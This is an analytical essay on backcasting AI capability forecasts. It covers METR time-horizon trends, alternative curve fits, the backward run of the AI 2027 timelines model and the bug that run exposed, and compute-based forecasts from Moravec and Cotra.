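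The slope also matters most for forecasts. METR gives an example that extrapolates from o1's 39-minute horizon to the date when horizons reach one month of working time. Halving every horizon delays that date by 0.6 years, while doubling the doubling time delays it by 4.8 years.

The short tasks that made GPT-2 measurable can distort estimates for newer models. A strong model occasionally fails a very easy task, and the formula can fit these failures only by making the whole curve shallower. In the March note, METR took the results of Claude Opus 4.6, Anthropic's model of early 2026, and changed every failure on tasks under 15 minutes to a success. Although this made the results strictly better, the estimated 50 per cent horizon fell from 12 hours to 9. METR tried several alternative curves, and the one that best predicted results on held-out tasks used the same steepness for every model.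 The horizon estimates from the reasonable alternatives differed by a factor of about 1.5 for Opus 4.6, and by less for most other models.

### Four curves, one set of data

The calculations so far have assumed steady exponential growth. *METR's data can't distinguish between trajectories*, a reanalysis from early 2026, tests this assumption by fitting four curves to the data behind *Time Horizon 1.1*. Its statistical model gives each AI system an ability score and, unlike METR's own model, lets tasks of the same length differ in difficulty. The four curves describe ability over time: a straight line, which means exponential growth in the time horizon; a quadratic, which accelerates; a power law, which can be straight or accelerate; and an S-curve, which levels off.

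All four fitted about equally well. Their forecasts of when the 50 per cent horizon will reach two very long durations did not agree.

| Shape | One month | 125 years |
|---|---|---|
| Straight line | September 2028 | July 2032 |
| Power law | January 2028 | June 2030 |
| Quadratic | November 2027 | December 2029 |
| S-curve | Almost never | Almost never |

A METR researcher objected in the comments that the reanalysis had left out the models from before the *1.1* data, and that results going back to GPT-2 would probably favour the straight line or a power law close to it. The analyst tested this, the usual argument for a longer record, by refitting all four shapes to the full series. The scores were even closer together than before. Adding the early models introduced a visible kink around the time of Claude 3.5 Sonnet in mid-2024, which no single smooth curve fit well. The analyst concluded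 that there isn't much reason to go back so far.

Old data seem more useful than that, because results from early models can rule out some curve shapes, though not these four. METR found in its 2025 paper that linear growth in the time horizon and hyperbolic growth, which reaches infinity at a finite date, both fit the series since 2019 poorly. The comparison also used leave-one-out scores, which measure how well a curve predicts single results removed from the middle of the data. A hindcast would be a harder test, but the reanalysis did not include one, and with so few models it might not have been conclusive.

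Extended backward, a quadratic curve that accelerates into the future reaches a lowest point, before which it implies that older systems were more capable than newer ones. Nobody proposes it as a description of the 1990s, so it has to be a local approximation, and the data don't show how far into the future the approximation holds. The choice of curve matters because, according to METR, changing one parameter for the strength of the acceleration can move the predicted arrival of the first automated coder from 2028 to 2050 in the AI Futures Project's model, which builds on METR's data.

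### Linking benchmarks together

METR had to write new tasks to reach GPT-2. A capability index can instead use tests that people ran at the time, provided that the tests overlap. Ho and colleagues assume that model $m$'s score on benchmark $b$ depends on the gap between the model's capability $C_m$ and the benchmark's difficulty $D_b$:

$$\text{score}(m,b) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-\alpha_b (C_m - D_b)}}$$

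The slope $\alpha_b$ describes how quickly scores on that benchmark rise with capability. The formula is close to METR's, except that difficulty comes from the models' scores instead of from how long people take to do the tasks.

Suppose an old model gets 50 per cent on an easy test and a middle model gets 88 per cent. With a slope of 1, the middle model is 2 units more capable. If the middle model then gets 50 per cent on a hard test and a new model gets 88 per cent, the new model is another 2 units ahead. That puts it 4 units above the old model, although the two never took the same test. This comparison depends entirely on the middle model's scores, so if either is wrong, for example because the model had seen the questions in training, the estimated gap between the old and new models is wrong too.

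Real data contain many such links, and the fit uses all of them at once, but the 1,324 scores behind it cover only about a fifth of the possible pairings of model and benchmark. Ho and colleagues leave out any model with scores on three benchmarks or fewer, because its place on the scale would be too uncertain. The oldest benchmark in the collection, a word-prediction test called LAMBADA, dates from 2016, so tests easy enough for early models exist, but too few models have scores on both the old tests and the newer ones.

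The index doesn't remove floor effects either. Few models do well on the newest benchmarks, so most scores are on the flat bottom of the curve. Ho and colleagues think the fit therefore overestimates how hard these benchmarks are. Guessing gives a score of 25 per cent on a four-option test, but the basic formula allows scores to fall to zero. A very weak old model can then look more capable than it is, which would make the estimated long-run trend too slow.

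Ho and colleagues use only data from 2023 onwards in their main analysis, because the earlier data cover only a handful of models, which they consider less representative for forecasting. In this window, frontier capability rises by 0.55 units a year (95 per cent interval 0.45 to 0.67). They recognise that choosing the window gives them another way to overfit, so they also report results with the earlier data included, about 100 benchmark entries. The estimated trend then falls to 0.42 units a year (0.37 to 0.46), and the forecast frontier level three years ahead, in late 2028, drops from about 4.5 to about 3.8. GPT-5 was already at about 2.6, so the forecast gain falls by more than a third, from about 1.9 to 1.2.

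The estimated step from GPT-3 to GPT-4 is about 0.6 units and the step from GPT-4 to GPT-5 is about 1, although many people were more impressed by the first. Ho and colleagues suggest that the second step felt smaller because there were many releases between GPT-4 and GPT-5, but they warn that the estimates for the earlier models are especially unreliable.

Ho and colleagues fitted a conversion between the index and METR's time-horizon series, using models that appear in both. One additional unit on the index corresponds to a time horizon about 40 times longer. The table applies this conversion to their trends for different periods. The last row uses their finding that the trend sped up in April 2024, from 0.35 to 0.69 units a year.

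| Data from | Doubling time, METR (January 2026) | Doubling time, converted from Ho and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| 2019 | 196 days | About 163 days |
| 2023 | 131 days | About 125 days |
| 2024 | 89 days | About 100 days |

In both sources, a later start gives a faster rate, by roughly the same amount. Together they are better evidence of a real acceleration than either series alone, because they use mostly different tests. They aren't fully independent, since the conversion was fitted to METR's horizons and both series follow many of the same models. Ho and colleagues also tested their method for detecting accelerations on artificial data that contained none, and it falsely detected one 38 per cent of the time on average. With the pre-2023 entries restored, the method still found a speed-up of about 1.7 times in mid-2024.

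Ho and colleagues also ran one hindcast. They fitted the trend in frontier capability up to the start of September 2024 and extended it over the following year. The forecast was slightly below the actual scores. Including the older data made it lower still, because capability grew more slowly in those earlier years.

Old data is still worth using despite this result. Ho and colleagues deliberately chose September 2024 as the most unfavourable date, just before reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering, began to lead the frontier. Every model that advanced the frontier after October 2024 was a reasoning model. The hindcast shows how well a trend predicts when the method of building AI changes, but it can't show how often such changes happen. A very short window would also have predicted badly. GPT-4 scored 1.60 in March 2023 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored 1.81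 in June 2024. A line through these two points reaches about 2.0 by August 2025, when GPT-5 scored 2.65.

### How few sources the record has

Both series must stay comparable when the tests change. *Frontier AI Forecasting Has a Measurement Problem*, a single-author preprint from August 2026, examined this for METR's revision using seven models with horizons under both the old and new versions. If the revision had only shifted every horizon by the same percentage, the slope of the new horizons against the old on a logarithmic scale would be 1. The estimated slope was 1.21 (95 per cent interval 1.02 to 1.39).

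A slope of 1.21 means that a doubling on the old version corresponds to a 2.3-fold increase on the new one. Horizons that doubled every 207 days on the old tasks would appear to double every 172 days on the new tasks, with no change in the models. Joining old values for early models to new values for late ones would therefore produce a trend that mixes progress with the change of test. However, seven models are too few to measure the slope well. By the audit's estimate, reliably detecting a slope that differs from 1 by 10 per cent would take about 31 models tested on both versions.

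Changing benchmarks completely is even riskier. The audit compared six models' scores on MMLU, a large multiple-choice exam, and on its harder successor, MMLU-Pro. The slope of the line relating the two sets of scores was 0.98 or 1.98, depending on which scale the scores were first converted to. With a slope of 0.98, moving to the new exam looks like a shift in scores, while with 1.98 it nearly doubles apparent progress. According to the audit, the kind of scale that gave 0.98 is more natural for scores that can't go below 0 or above 100 per cent, but that doesn't make it correct.

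Of the 62 AI systems in the audit, 43 have an estimate of the computation used in training and 26 have a METR time horizon, but only seven have both. All 35 open-weight models, which anyone can download, have a computation estimate but no METR horizon, while 19 of the 27 closed models have no computation estimate. A forecaster who wants to relate capability to computation and extend that relation to before 2019 would have to estimate it from the seven systems that have both.

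METR also supplied 52 of the 71 quantitative results in the audit. By a standard measure, the results are as concentrated as if fewer than two sources had contributed equally. The audit covers only a selection of the available records, so these shares describe that selection. The reliance on few sources is worse for the years before 2023, which a backcast most needs, because METR's horizons from that period come from three models, all made by one developer and tested on one set of very short tasks.

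The audit proposes retesting a fixed panel of open-weight models whenever a benchmark changes. This would work for GPT-2, whose weights are public, so researchers could still correct its 2-second horizon with a better set of short tasks. Outside researchers can no longer test the original GPT-3, which was available only through OpenAI's service.

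## Running the AI 2027 timelines model backwards

METR's measurements of old models can also be used to test a published forecast. AI 2027's *Timelines Forecast* (2025) estimated when a leading AI company would have a "superhuman coder", a system that can do any coding task the company's best engineer does, but much faster and more cheaply. The simpler of its two methods extends METR's time horizons forward until they are long enough for such a system. In June 2025, titotal extended the same formula backward.

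### The two curves

The model starts in April 2025 with an 80 per cent time horizon of 15 minutes, METR's figure for Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet. The first doubling takes 4.5 months. The forecasters considered two main possibilities for later doublings. Either each also takes 4.5 months, or growth is superexponential and each takes 10 per cent less time than the one before, so the second takes 4.05 months and the third about 3.6. They gave 45 per cent of the weight to the superexponential version and 10 per cent to doublings that get slower.

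In the superexponential version, the number of months needed for $n$ doublings is

$$4.5\,(1 + 0.9 + 0.9^2 + \dots + 0.9^{\,n-1}) = 45\,(1 - 0.9^n)$$

Setting this equal to $t$ and solving for $n$ gives the time horizon $t$ months after the start:

$$H(t) = H_0 \times 2^{n}, \qquad n = \frac{\ln(1 - 0.1t/4.5)}{\ln 0.9}$$

Here $H_0$ is the 15-minute starting horizon. A doubling that begins at time $t$ takes $4.5 - 0.1t$ months, so the doubling time falls by about three days every month. It reaches zero after 45 months, in January 2029, when the horizon becomes infinite.

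titotal objected that this date depends only on the first doubling time and the 10 per cent reduction, so the starting horizon makes no difference to it. A Reddit user changed the 15 minutes to 15 nanoseconds, and the simulation's most likely date for a superhuman coder was still mid-2026. The AI Futures Project replied that anyone who lowers the starting horizon should also lengthen the first doubling, because the difficulty of a doubling depends on how capable AI already is. That amounts to moving back along the same curve, which passes 15 nanoseconds about 160 years before 2025. The reply is reasonable, but it commits the team to a curve with definite values for past dates, and some of those can be checked.

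### Six years back and thirteen years back

The full model also has a term for AI speeding up AI research, but the table shows the two curves without it.

| Date relative to April 2025 | Constant doublings | Each doubling 10% shorter | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 13 years before | 33 nanoseconds | 0.05 seconds | 1.4 million |
| 6 years before | 0.014 seconds | 1.7 seconds | 120 |
| 2 years before | 22 seconds | 54 seconds | 2.4 |
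| Start | 15 minutes | 15 minutes | 1 |
| 2 years after | 10 hours | 38 hours | 3.7 |
| 3 years after | 64 hours | 9,900 hours | 150 |

The superexponential curve is higher than the curve with a constant doubling time in the past as well as in the future. Its doubling time gets longer going backward, reaching nearly 12 months by 2019, so over six years it falls by only about 9 doublings, while the other curve falls by 16.

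Six years before the model's start date is April 2019, two months after GPT-2 came out. METR put GPT-2's 50 per cent horizon at 2 seconds. If its 80 per cent horizon was about a fifth of that, as is typical of the models METR has measured, the correct value is about 0.4 seconds, so the superexponential curve is about four times too high and the constant one about thirty times too low. GPT-3, which came out in May 2020, has a measured 80 per cent horizon of 2 seconds. For that date, the superexponential curve gives 3.9 seconds and the constant one 0.12. The constant curve was bound to come out too low, because its 4.5-month doubling time reflects the faster growth since 2024, while the average since 2019 was about seven months.

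By 2012 the curves are 1.4 million times apart, with one at 33 nanoseconds and the other at about a twentieth of a second. People can't do a task in either time, so METR's method can't show which curve is closer to the truth. The gap between the curves is largest where there is no evidence about either, so running a model further back makes the test stricter only if there are measurements from the earlier date.

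### titotal's backcast

titotal ran the whole model backward, including the research speed-up. The model measures progress in months at the 2024 pace. If $p$ is the progress made since the start and $p_f$ the progress needed for a superhuman coder, the published code set the speed of research on algorithms to

$$V = m_0 \left(\frac{m_f}{m_0}\right)^{p/p_f}$$

Here $m_0$ is the speed-up at the start, about 1.1, and $m_f$ is the speed-up once there is a superhuman coder. Eli Lifland, one of the forecasters, had a median of 8.5 for $m_f$. The code then averaged $V$ with 1, on the assumption that AI would not speed up the growth of computing power.

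Before the start date, $p$ is negative and $V$ falls towards zero, so the combined speed falls towards one half. Using the median parameters of another forecaster, Nikola Jurkovic, titotal found a speed of about 0.6 in 2022 and 1.1 in 2025. These rounded figures mean that AI progress was about 80 per cent faster in 2025 than in 2022 (titotal writes 66 per cent). Jurkovic himself guessed, in the forecast's appendix, that chatbots and coding assistants had made algorithmic progress 3 to 30 per cent faster in 2022–2024 than it would have been without them.

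titotal thought the forecasters had entered 1.1 for the present and assumed that this would make the model agree with their guess. But the guess compares research with AI tools to research without them, so the formula should also have given about 1 for 2022. By titotal's calculation, it could do that and still give 1.1 for 2025 only if a superhuman coder sped up research by a factor of just 1.17, which would remove most of the feedback that makes the forecast so early.

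The time horizons also fitted METR's data poorly. With the speed-up included, titotal's superexponential curve didn't match at all, and the constant-doubling curve was closer but not especially good. The team reran the backcast with Lifland's parameters, adding representative runs from the simulation, and got a similar result.

A reader commented on titotal's post that a speed-up below 1 is an unfair extrapolation, because researchers in 2022 would have worked without any AI tools that slowed them down, so the real speed-up would have been 1. That is right about researchers, but the code did not set 1 as a minimum. It used 0.6 as the actual pace of progress, and it used the same formula to calculate how quickly research would accelerate in the future.

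### The bug and the authors' reply

The AI Futures Project's reply came in late 2025. It agreed that values below 1 made no sense and attributed them to a bug. Lifland had meant the formula to apply only to the part of the speed-up above 1:

$$V = 1 + (m_0 - 1)\left(\frac{m_f - 1}{m_0 - 1}\right)^{p/p_f}$$

The speed-up in the corrected formula can't fall below 1. The original write-up was too vague to show which formula was intended, but the team points out that the code stored the parameters with 1 subtracted, which would be odd if the published formula were the intended one. The correction also affects the forecast, lowering the speed-up halfway to a superhuman coder from 3.06 to 1.87.

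A rough calculation shows why the bug had opposite effects on the two backcasts. It uses Lifland's speed-up values and assumes that a superhuman coder is 60 months away at the 2024 pace, an assumption the team makes in one of its checks. The figures are the 80 per cent horizons each version gives for April 2019. The target for that date is about 0.4 seconds.

| Research speed-up | Constant doublings | Each doubling 10% shorter |
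|---|---|---|
| Left out | 0.014 seconds | 1.7 seconds |
| As in the published code | 0.26 seconds | 5.4 seconds |
| Corrected | 0.012 seconds | 1.6 seconds |

The bug made past research slower in the model, so going back six calendar years undid only about 53 months of progress and both horizons came out longer. This happened to bring the constant curve, which would otherwise have been far too low, close to the target, but it pushed the superexponential curve further above it. In the team's corrected graphs, the superexponential backcast likewise improved, while the constant one got worse for the three earliest models and better for those since 2024.

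The team says the improved fit was largely luck, because nobody had run a backcast before publication, and that they would have found the bug if they had. The backcast exposed this error in the formula, and correcting it alone made the median date for a superhuman coder nine months later. This is a good argument for backcasting even when the historical data are poor.

Other corrections had a larger combined effect. The project paid titotal and another critic, Peter Johnson, $500 each for the problems they found. After the team addressed all of these and made a few small changes of its own, the time-horizon method's median with Lifland's parameters moved from August 2027 to November 2029. The probability of a superhuman coder by the end of 2027 fell from about 55 per cent to about 30 per cent.

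The team also compared the corrected speed-ups with guesses about past values. Six people, all project members or contributors to the original forecast, estimated how much each earlier model had sped up AI research. In one version, the team drew a curve from the combined estimate for GPT-3, a speed-up of 1.0008, through the estimate of 1.09 for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, and continued it for 60 months. If the excess over 1 grows by a constant percentage each month, the final speed-up is about 14. With a guess of 1.002 for GPT-3, it would be about 6. No experiment could tell 1.0008 from 1.002, so this backcast is little help in judging whether Lifland's 8.5 is right.

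### How much weight a backcast deserves

The AI Futures Project regards backcasts as useful but doesn't want them to constrain its models strongly, because METR's trend is a single noisy series that combines three sets of tasks with different properties, and because the trend could change. The project gives much less weight to models before GPT-3.5, because the one-step tasks METR used for them seem different in kind from the rest. It thinks GPT-3's 80 per cent horizon should be essentially zero rather than 2 seconds.

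The 10 per cent reduction can instead be fitted to GPT-2, keeping the 15-minute start and the 4.5-month first doubling. If GPT-2's 80 per cent horizon was 1 second in April 2019, each doubling must be about 8 per cent shorter than the last, and the curve becomes infinite in late 2029. If the horizon was 0.4 seconds, the reduction is about 5.5 per cent and the date is early 2032. If it was 0.1 seconds, the reduction is 2.7 per cent and the date is 2039. An uncertainty of less than a second in GPT-2's horizon therefore moves the predicted date by more than nine years.

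Leaving out the old models doesn't solve this, because the points the team trusts least are also the ones that best separate its curves. Two years before the start, the constant and superexponential curves differ by a factor of only 2.4, which an unusually easy or hard set of tasks could explain.

titotal made a similar point by drawing six curves that arguably fit METR's data if one accepts a plausible reason for ignoring some of it. They reach Jurkovic's threshold for a superhuman coder, an 80 per cent horizon of six weeks of work, at dates from mid-2026 to never. The team liked this part of the critique and wrote that it would have been at home on its own blog.

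The forecast's other method, "benchmarks and gaps", did worse. It starts from the point when AI reaches a high score on RE-Bench, METR's set of research-engineering tasks, and adds the estimated time needed to overcome the remaining obstacles. When titotal ran its time-horizon part backward, the constant-doubling curve with Lifland's parameters was far from the data and implied that AI progress would stop for two years and then resume. The team replied that the comparison was unfair because this method measures tasks by how long top experts take, and METR's testers were not top experts. Adjusting for that would raise both curves about fivefold, which would improve the superexponential curve's fit to recent models but worsen its fit to those before 2023. The team has since dropped the RE-Bench part, agreeing that it served little purpose.

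### Why the authors kept the superexponential curve

The data can't determine the shape of the curve, so the team relies mainly on two arguments about long tasks. The first is that an AI better than people at coding tasks of every length would have an infinite time horizon. If AI reaches that level with finite computation and algorithmic progress, its horizon must at some point grow faster than exponentially. The second is that long tasks have more in common with one another than short ones do. A two-minute task may depend on one piece of specialised knowledge, while projects lasting years mostly depend on planning, dividing up work and noticing mistakes. An AI that has learned to do these things well enough for a thousand-year project may therefore need to learn little more for a two-thousand-year one.

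titotal is not persuaded by either. With the median parameters, the horizon would grow from 1,000 to 10,000 years of work in about five weeks, and titotal asks what could cause this, since computing power, data and staff would hardly change in that time and the model counts the help from AI researchers separately. A person can learn on the job during a long project, but an AI would need new training, which takes longer than five weeks. titotal also doubts that long tasks are relatively easy for language models, because there are far more examples and tutorials for short ones.

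The backcast has little bearing on this disagreement. Lifland expects substantial acceleration to begin when time horizons reach between weeks and months of work, but the longest 80 per cent horizon in the data behind the original forecast was 15 minutes. He also estimated how much easier doublings become, without first checking what his answers would mean for the curve. Comparing tasks of a few hours with tasks of a few weeks implied that each doubling is about 7 per cent easier than the last, while comparing weeks with years implied 30 per cent. His estimates therefore suggest that a reduction applied equally at all lengths is too strong for short tasks, which are all that a backcast covers.

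A revision in May 2025 went further and let the superexponential growth begin only when the horizon reached some later threshold. Such a curve is identical to the constant-doubling curve when run backward, so past measurements could not be evidence for or against the acceleration. titotal complained that this also removed one of the original reasons for expecting acceleration, the apparent speed-up in recent METR results.

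In the comments on titotal's post, Daniel Kokotajlo of the AI Futures Project said the superexponential barely affected the final result and that he could have avoided much of the criticism by assuming a faster exponential. Before the research speed-up, however, the superexponential curve reaches Jurkovic's six-week threshold in 29 months, compared with 45 for the constant curve, and Lifland's threshold of ten years of work in 37 months, compared with 73.

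### The successor model and its updates

The AI Futures Model of December 2025 replaced both methods. Its simulation starts in 2012 instead of 2025, so its runs include about thirteen years of history. It keeps the shrinking doublings but measures them in effective compute instead of months. Effective compute is training computation multiplied by the gain from better algorithms. The model also has many more parameters. METR's *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032* (2026) counts 33, compared with 8 in its own model.

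The team used backcasts while building the new model. It looked at past research speed-ups when choosing the structure and parameters of the part that models research automation, and the backcast also influenced its estimate of how much easier each doubling becomes. The median estimate is now 8 per cent. The team rejected 30 per cent partly because it "backcasts poorly". In the old model, 30 per cent would have given AI a half-minute horizon in April 2019, roughly seventy times too long.

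This is a sensible way to build a model, but a good match with the past is then no longer an independent test of it. METR's data informed both the current doubling time and the choice of 8 per cent, and the speed-ups that guided the automation part were the team's own estimates. There are no METR horizons for 2012 to 2018, so the longer simulation adds no check on the time-horizon curve. METR calculates that an error in the 8 per cent parameter alone can move the forecast by about two decades. A hindcast from 2023, for example, would test the model more rigorously.

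Neither of the 2026 updates discusses such a test, or any other backcast. The AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), published in April, incorporated METR's revised series and several newer models. Kokotajlo shortened his estimate of the current doubling time from 5.5 to 4 months, and Lifland shortened his to 4.5. The update also revised forecasts for an automated coder, an AI that a company would keep over all its human programmers. Kokotajlo reduced the 80 per cent horizon he thought necessary for one from three years to one year, because Claude Opus 4.6 had impressed him. His median date for an automated coder moved from late 2029 to mid-2028, and Lifland's from early 2032 to mid-2030.

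In August, *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026) introduced two alternatives to the time horizon: the leading AI company's revenue and "coding uplift", the factor by which AI speeds up programmers. The team prefers coding uplift. In a simplified version, uplift minus 1 doubles at a constant rate. Kokotajlo's medians are an uplift of 2 at the time of the update, a doubling time of 5 months, and an uplift of 20 for an automated coder, which together imply an automated coder around May 2028.

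Run backward from August 2026, these numbers give an uplift of 1.11 in April 2025 and 1.01 in January 2024. The formula never falls below 1, so it can't repeat the error of 2025. The second figure looks slightly low, since the team's earlier estimate for AI research as a whole was 1.03 to 1.08 during 2024 and coding has presumably gained more than the rest. But even the present value is too uncertain for such a small miss to mean much. Kokotajlo treats 1.04, from a METR study, as something like a lower bound, while responses to an April 2026 survey of Anthropic's staff averaged 4. Uplift may be a better guide than the time horizon to when coding is automated, but its record is even shorter and less reliable.

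### Grading the predictions made in 2025

The AI Futures Project also compares the scenario's predictions, which it wrote down in April 2025, with later events. This gives the scenario a track record, but it doesn't show whether the model would have worked in 2019.

In April 2026 the team estimated that the world was moving at roughly 65 per cent of the scenario's pace. In August its estimate was 70 to 90 per cent, depending on which measures it included and how it combined them. Faster progress may not explain all of the rise, because the August assessment dropped some predictions about benchmarks in mid-2025 and computing power in late 2025. The largest miss was public interest in AI, which was lower in the team's chosen survey than the scenario had predicted. The team also lowered its estimate of how much AI was speeding up research when the scenario began, which reduced the score for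 that prediction.

The scenario has a superhuman coder arriving in March 2027, but when it came out Kokotajlo's overall median was 2028 and Lifland's was 2030, so a score below 100 per cent doesn't mean that their forecasts were too early. The scenario takes 23 months to reach that point, so arrival in mid-2028 would correspond to a pace of about 60 per cent, and arrival in mid-2030 to less than 40 per cent. If the August score is right and the pace holds, a superhuman coder will arrive before either date.

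Scott Alexander and Kokotajlo, two of the scenario's authors, also compared new METR results with a graph published to illustrate the scenario's time horizons. They presented the match as support for the forecast, though Kokotajlo added that it was much too early to call. The curve had not come from the timelines model, as titotal pointed out, and the team apologised for this. The team later found that it had also drawn the curve wrongly, making each doubling of the horizon's logarithm easier instead of each doubling of the horizon. The mistaken curve rose faster in 2025 than typical runs of the real model, so the team argues that the comparison understated the evidence for its forecast.

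GPT-5, released on 7 August 2025, had an 80 per cent horizon of 26 minutes. The increase since Claude 3.7 Sonnet's release in February implies a doubling time of about seven months, in line with METR's long-run trend. The team says that counting from the timelines model's publication on 1 April gives about four months, but its calculation uses an interval of 3.2 months. The correct interval is 4.2 months, which gives a doubling time of about 5.3 months. The timelines model's two main curves both predicted about 29 minutes for GPT-5's release date, close to the measured value. Since both curves begin with the same 4.5-month doubling, the result cannot help choose between them.

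## Compute-based forecasts re-run from earlier dates

Before METR's time horizons existed, the most detailed forecasts of advanced AI started from computing power. The forecaster estimates how much computation it would take to produce AI at about human level, projects how much developers can afford each year, and finds the year when they can afford enough. Records of computing go back much further than METR's measurements, so in principle forecasters can backcast this method much further.

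Let $C_0$ be the effective compute (training computation adjusted for better algorithms) that developers can afford now. If it grows by a factor $g$ each year and human-level AI requires $R$, the wait in years is

$$T = \frac{\log(R/C_0)}{\log g}$$

If the required compute is a thousand times what developers can afford and growth is tenfold a year, developers will reach it in three years. Growth comes mainly from bigger budgets, cheaper hardware and better algorithms.

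### Cotra's biological anchors

*Forecasting TAI with biological anchors* (Cotra, 2020), written for Open Philanthropy, is the best-known forecast of this kind. "TAI" is transformative AI, which would change the world at least as much as the Industrial Revolution did. Cotra used six comparisons with biology, called anchors, to estimate how much computation training such an AI would take, measured in FLOP (single arithmetic operations). GPT-3, the most advanced model of 2020, took about $10^{23}$ FLOP to train.

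| Anchor | Median requirement in 2020 (FLOP) | Requirement halves every | Most that algorithms can save |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lifetime: what a brain computes while growing up | $10^{28}$ | 3.5 years | 100-fold |
| Brain-sized network, short horizon | $10^{31}$ | 3 years | 100-fold |
| Genome: a network with as many parameters as the genome has bytes | $3 \times 10^{33}$ | 3 years | 1,000-fold |
| Brain-sized network, medium horizon | $3 \times 10^{34}$ | 2 years | 1,000-fold |
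| Brain-sized network, long horizon | $10^{38}$ | 2 years | 10,000-fold |
| Evolution: what all animal brains have computed | $10^{41}$ | 2 years | 100,000-fold |

The horizons in the table are Cotra's "effective horizon lengths", not METR's horizons. AI Futures Project's *Beyond The Last Horizon* quotes her definition, which is how much experience a model needs before it is clear whether a small change has made it better or worse. The effect is clear at once for a model that predicts the next word, but might take years to show for a model learning to run a company.

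Cotra gave the six anchors a combined weight of 90 per cent and kept 10 per cent for the possibility that all of them are too low. *A comment on Ajeya Cotra's draft report on AI timelines* points out that the resulting distribution covers more than 20 orders of magnitude. Combined with projections of price, spending and algorithms, the distribution gave a 10 per cent chance of transformative AI by 2031, 50 per cent by 2052 and almost 80 per cent by 2100, according to *Biological Anchors*, a 2022 essay by Scott Alexander. When she posted the work as *Draft report on AI timelines*, Cotra warned that her numbers were "very much in flux".

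In 2023 Tom Davidson added feedback to the method. *Davidson On Takeoff Speeds* describes a model in which impressive AI attracts investment, which pays for larger training runs, and AI also speeds up AI research directly. With his preferred settings, the model gives a date of about 2040 for AI that could do essentially all economic tasks.

### How far back the inputs go

Hardware has the longest record, since computer prices and speeds are known from the mid-twentieth century. For the recent trend, *Who's right about inputs to the biological anchors model?* cites an estimate by the research organisation Epoch AI that the best graphics chips gave $4.2 \times 10^{18}$ FLOP per dollar, a figure that rises by about 26 per cent a year. At that price, the medium-horizon requirement would cost about 7 quadrillion dollars, more than sixty times annual world economic output. Cheaper hardware alone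 would take a very long time to close that gap.

According to the Longterm Wiki, Epoch's database of training computation starts in 1950 and covers more than 3,200 models, and training computation has grown 4.4-fold a year since 2010. Growth was much slower before then. Extending the 4.4-fold rate backward from GPT-3 implies that training a model took less than one operation in about 1984, although researchers had been training small neural networks since the 1950s.

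Hardware that improves by 26 per cent a year accounts for little of a 4.4-fold annual rise in training compute. Most of the rise must have come from developers spending more and training for longer, which forecasters could not have learned from a long record of computer prices. A forecaster in 2010 who expected training runs to double in size every year would have predicted roughly a thousandfold increase by 2020 and a run the size of GPT-3 in 2031. The actual increase by 2020 was about 2.7 million-fold.

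Algorithmic progress has the shortest record. Cotra relied mainly on a 2020 paper by Hernandez and Brown, who retrained six image-recognition models dating from 2012 to 2019 until each matched AlexNet, the 2012 model. The last needed about 44 times less computation than AlexNet, so the computation required halved roughly every 16 months. Older records exist for other kinds of software, including chess and Go programs. From 1996 to 2017, the time commercial programs took to solve a standard set of optimisation problems on fixed hardware halved about every 13 months. Cotra set aside a 2013 survey of six such fields because it mostly predates modern neural networks.

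A hindcast of the complete method therefore can't start before about 2012 unless it uses a rate of algorithmic progress from some other kind of program. No data series exists for the requirement, because nobody has built the system in question.

### Moravec's date and Yudkowsky's objection

Forecasters were using computing power to predict when human-level AI would arrive long before 2012, so their predictions offer a track record. In *Mind Children* (1988), the roboticist Hans Moravec estimated from the workings of the retina that a human brain performs about $10^{13}$ operations a second. Extending the trend in computing, he expected a 10-million-dollar supercomputer to reach that speed before 2010 and a 1,000-dollar personal computer to reach it by 2030.

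*Biology-Inspired AGI Timelines* (Yudkowsky, 2021) treats 2010 as Moravec's date for human-level AI. Yudkowsky dates the $10^{13}$ machine to 2008, so he thinks the hardware forecast was nearly exact, but human-level AI did not follow. However, a section of Moravec's book is headed "Human equivalence in 40 years", which suggests 2028. Moravec may have thought researchers needed the hardware before they could begin the work, in which case his forecast hasn't failed yet.

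Yudkowsky also argues more generally that when AI arrives depends on how much computation is available, how much people know about building AI, and how much computation they need given that knowledge. Moravec had data only on the first of these. The brain runs on about 20 watts, but nobody would expect human-level AI in the year that computers could draw 20 watts. Brains and chips use energy too differently for the comparison to be useful in forecasting, and Yudkowsky thinks the same is true of computation.

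Yudkowsky adds that later forecasters kept replacing one biological quantity with another. Around 2006, someone online added up the computation of all the brains in evolutionary history and got about $10^{43}$ operations. Cotra then used the computation needed to train a brain-sized network. Yudkowsky expected this to fail as well, and noted that her median forecast was 30 years away, which matches an old joke that human-level AI is always forecast to be 30 years away.

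The essay is a dialogue written entirely by Yudkowsky. His Open Philanthropy character replies that Moravec made an obvious error, because he counted the computation needed to run a brain but not the computation needed to train one. The character also claims that Cotra's method would still have given a date of about 2050 if applied in earlier years, but offers no calculation.

Including training moves the forecast from 2010 to roughly 2030. By Yudkowsky's account, training a brain-sized network in Cotra's way takes about ten trillion times the computation needed to run it for a second. To finish in four months, or about ten million seconds, a developer would need a machine a million times faster than one just fast enough to run the network. That is about 20 doublings, or 20 years if hardware doubles every year, as it roughly does in Moravec's projection. The passing of 2010 is therefore little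 evidence against a forecast based on training.

But the correction contains look-ahead, because a forecaster in 1988 had no reason to allow for an enormous training phase. This is essentially Yudkowsky's answer. In 1988 people wrote a chess program and ran it, and networks with more than a few layers could not learn. Even in 2007, the leading entry in the Netflix Prize, a contest to predict film ratings, averaged 107 small models because nobody had a standard way to turn much more computation into one better model.

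Yudkowsky also tested Cotra's assumption that better algorithms halve the computation needed for a given result every two to three years. He calculated that, under this assumption, the methods of 2006 should match any neural network of 2021 with about 50 times as much computation, and should play Go at a professional level with 8 to 16 times as much as AlphaGo used. He found this absurd because the older methods could not make use of so much computation.

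His objection to using a single efficiency multiplier is sound, because a better algorithm may cut the compute needed for an easy task by a factor of 50 and make a hard task possible for the first time. But if anything, this suggests that algorithms were improving faster at the frontier than Cotra assumed, and that her date was therefore too late.

In *"Biological anchors" is about bounding, not pinpointing, AI timelines*, Open Philanthropy co-founder Holden Karnofsky accepts most of the criticisms of the method but still finds its estimates useful for limiting the range of plausible dates. Yudkowsky replies that an estimate of the compute needed gives no upper limit unless the design would work with that much compute. He suspected that a scaled-up GPT would level off not far beyond GPT-3, at about the level he expected of GPT-4.

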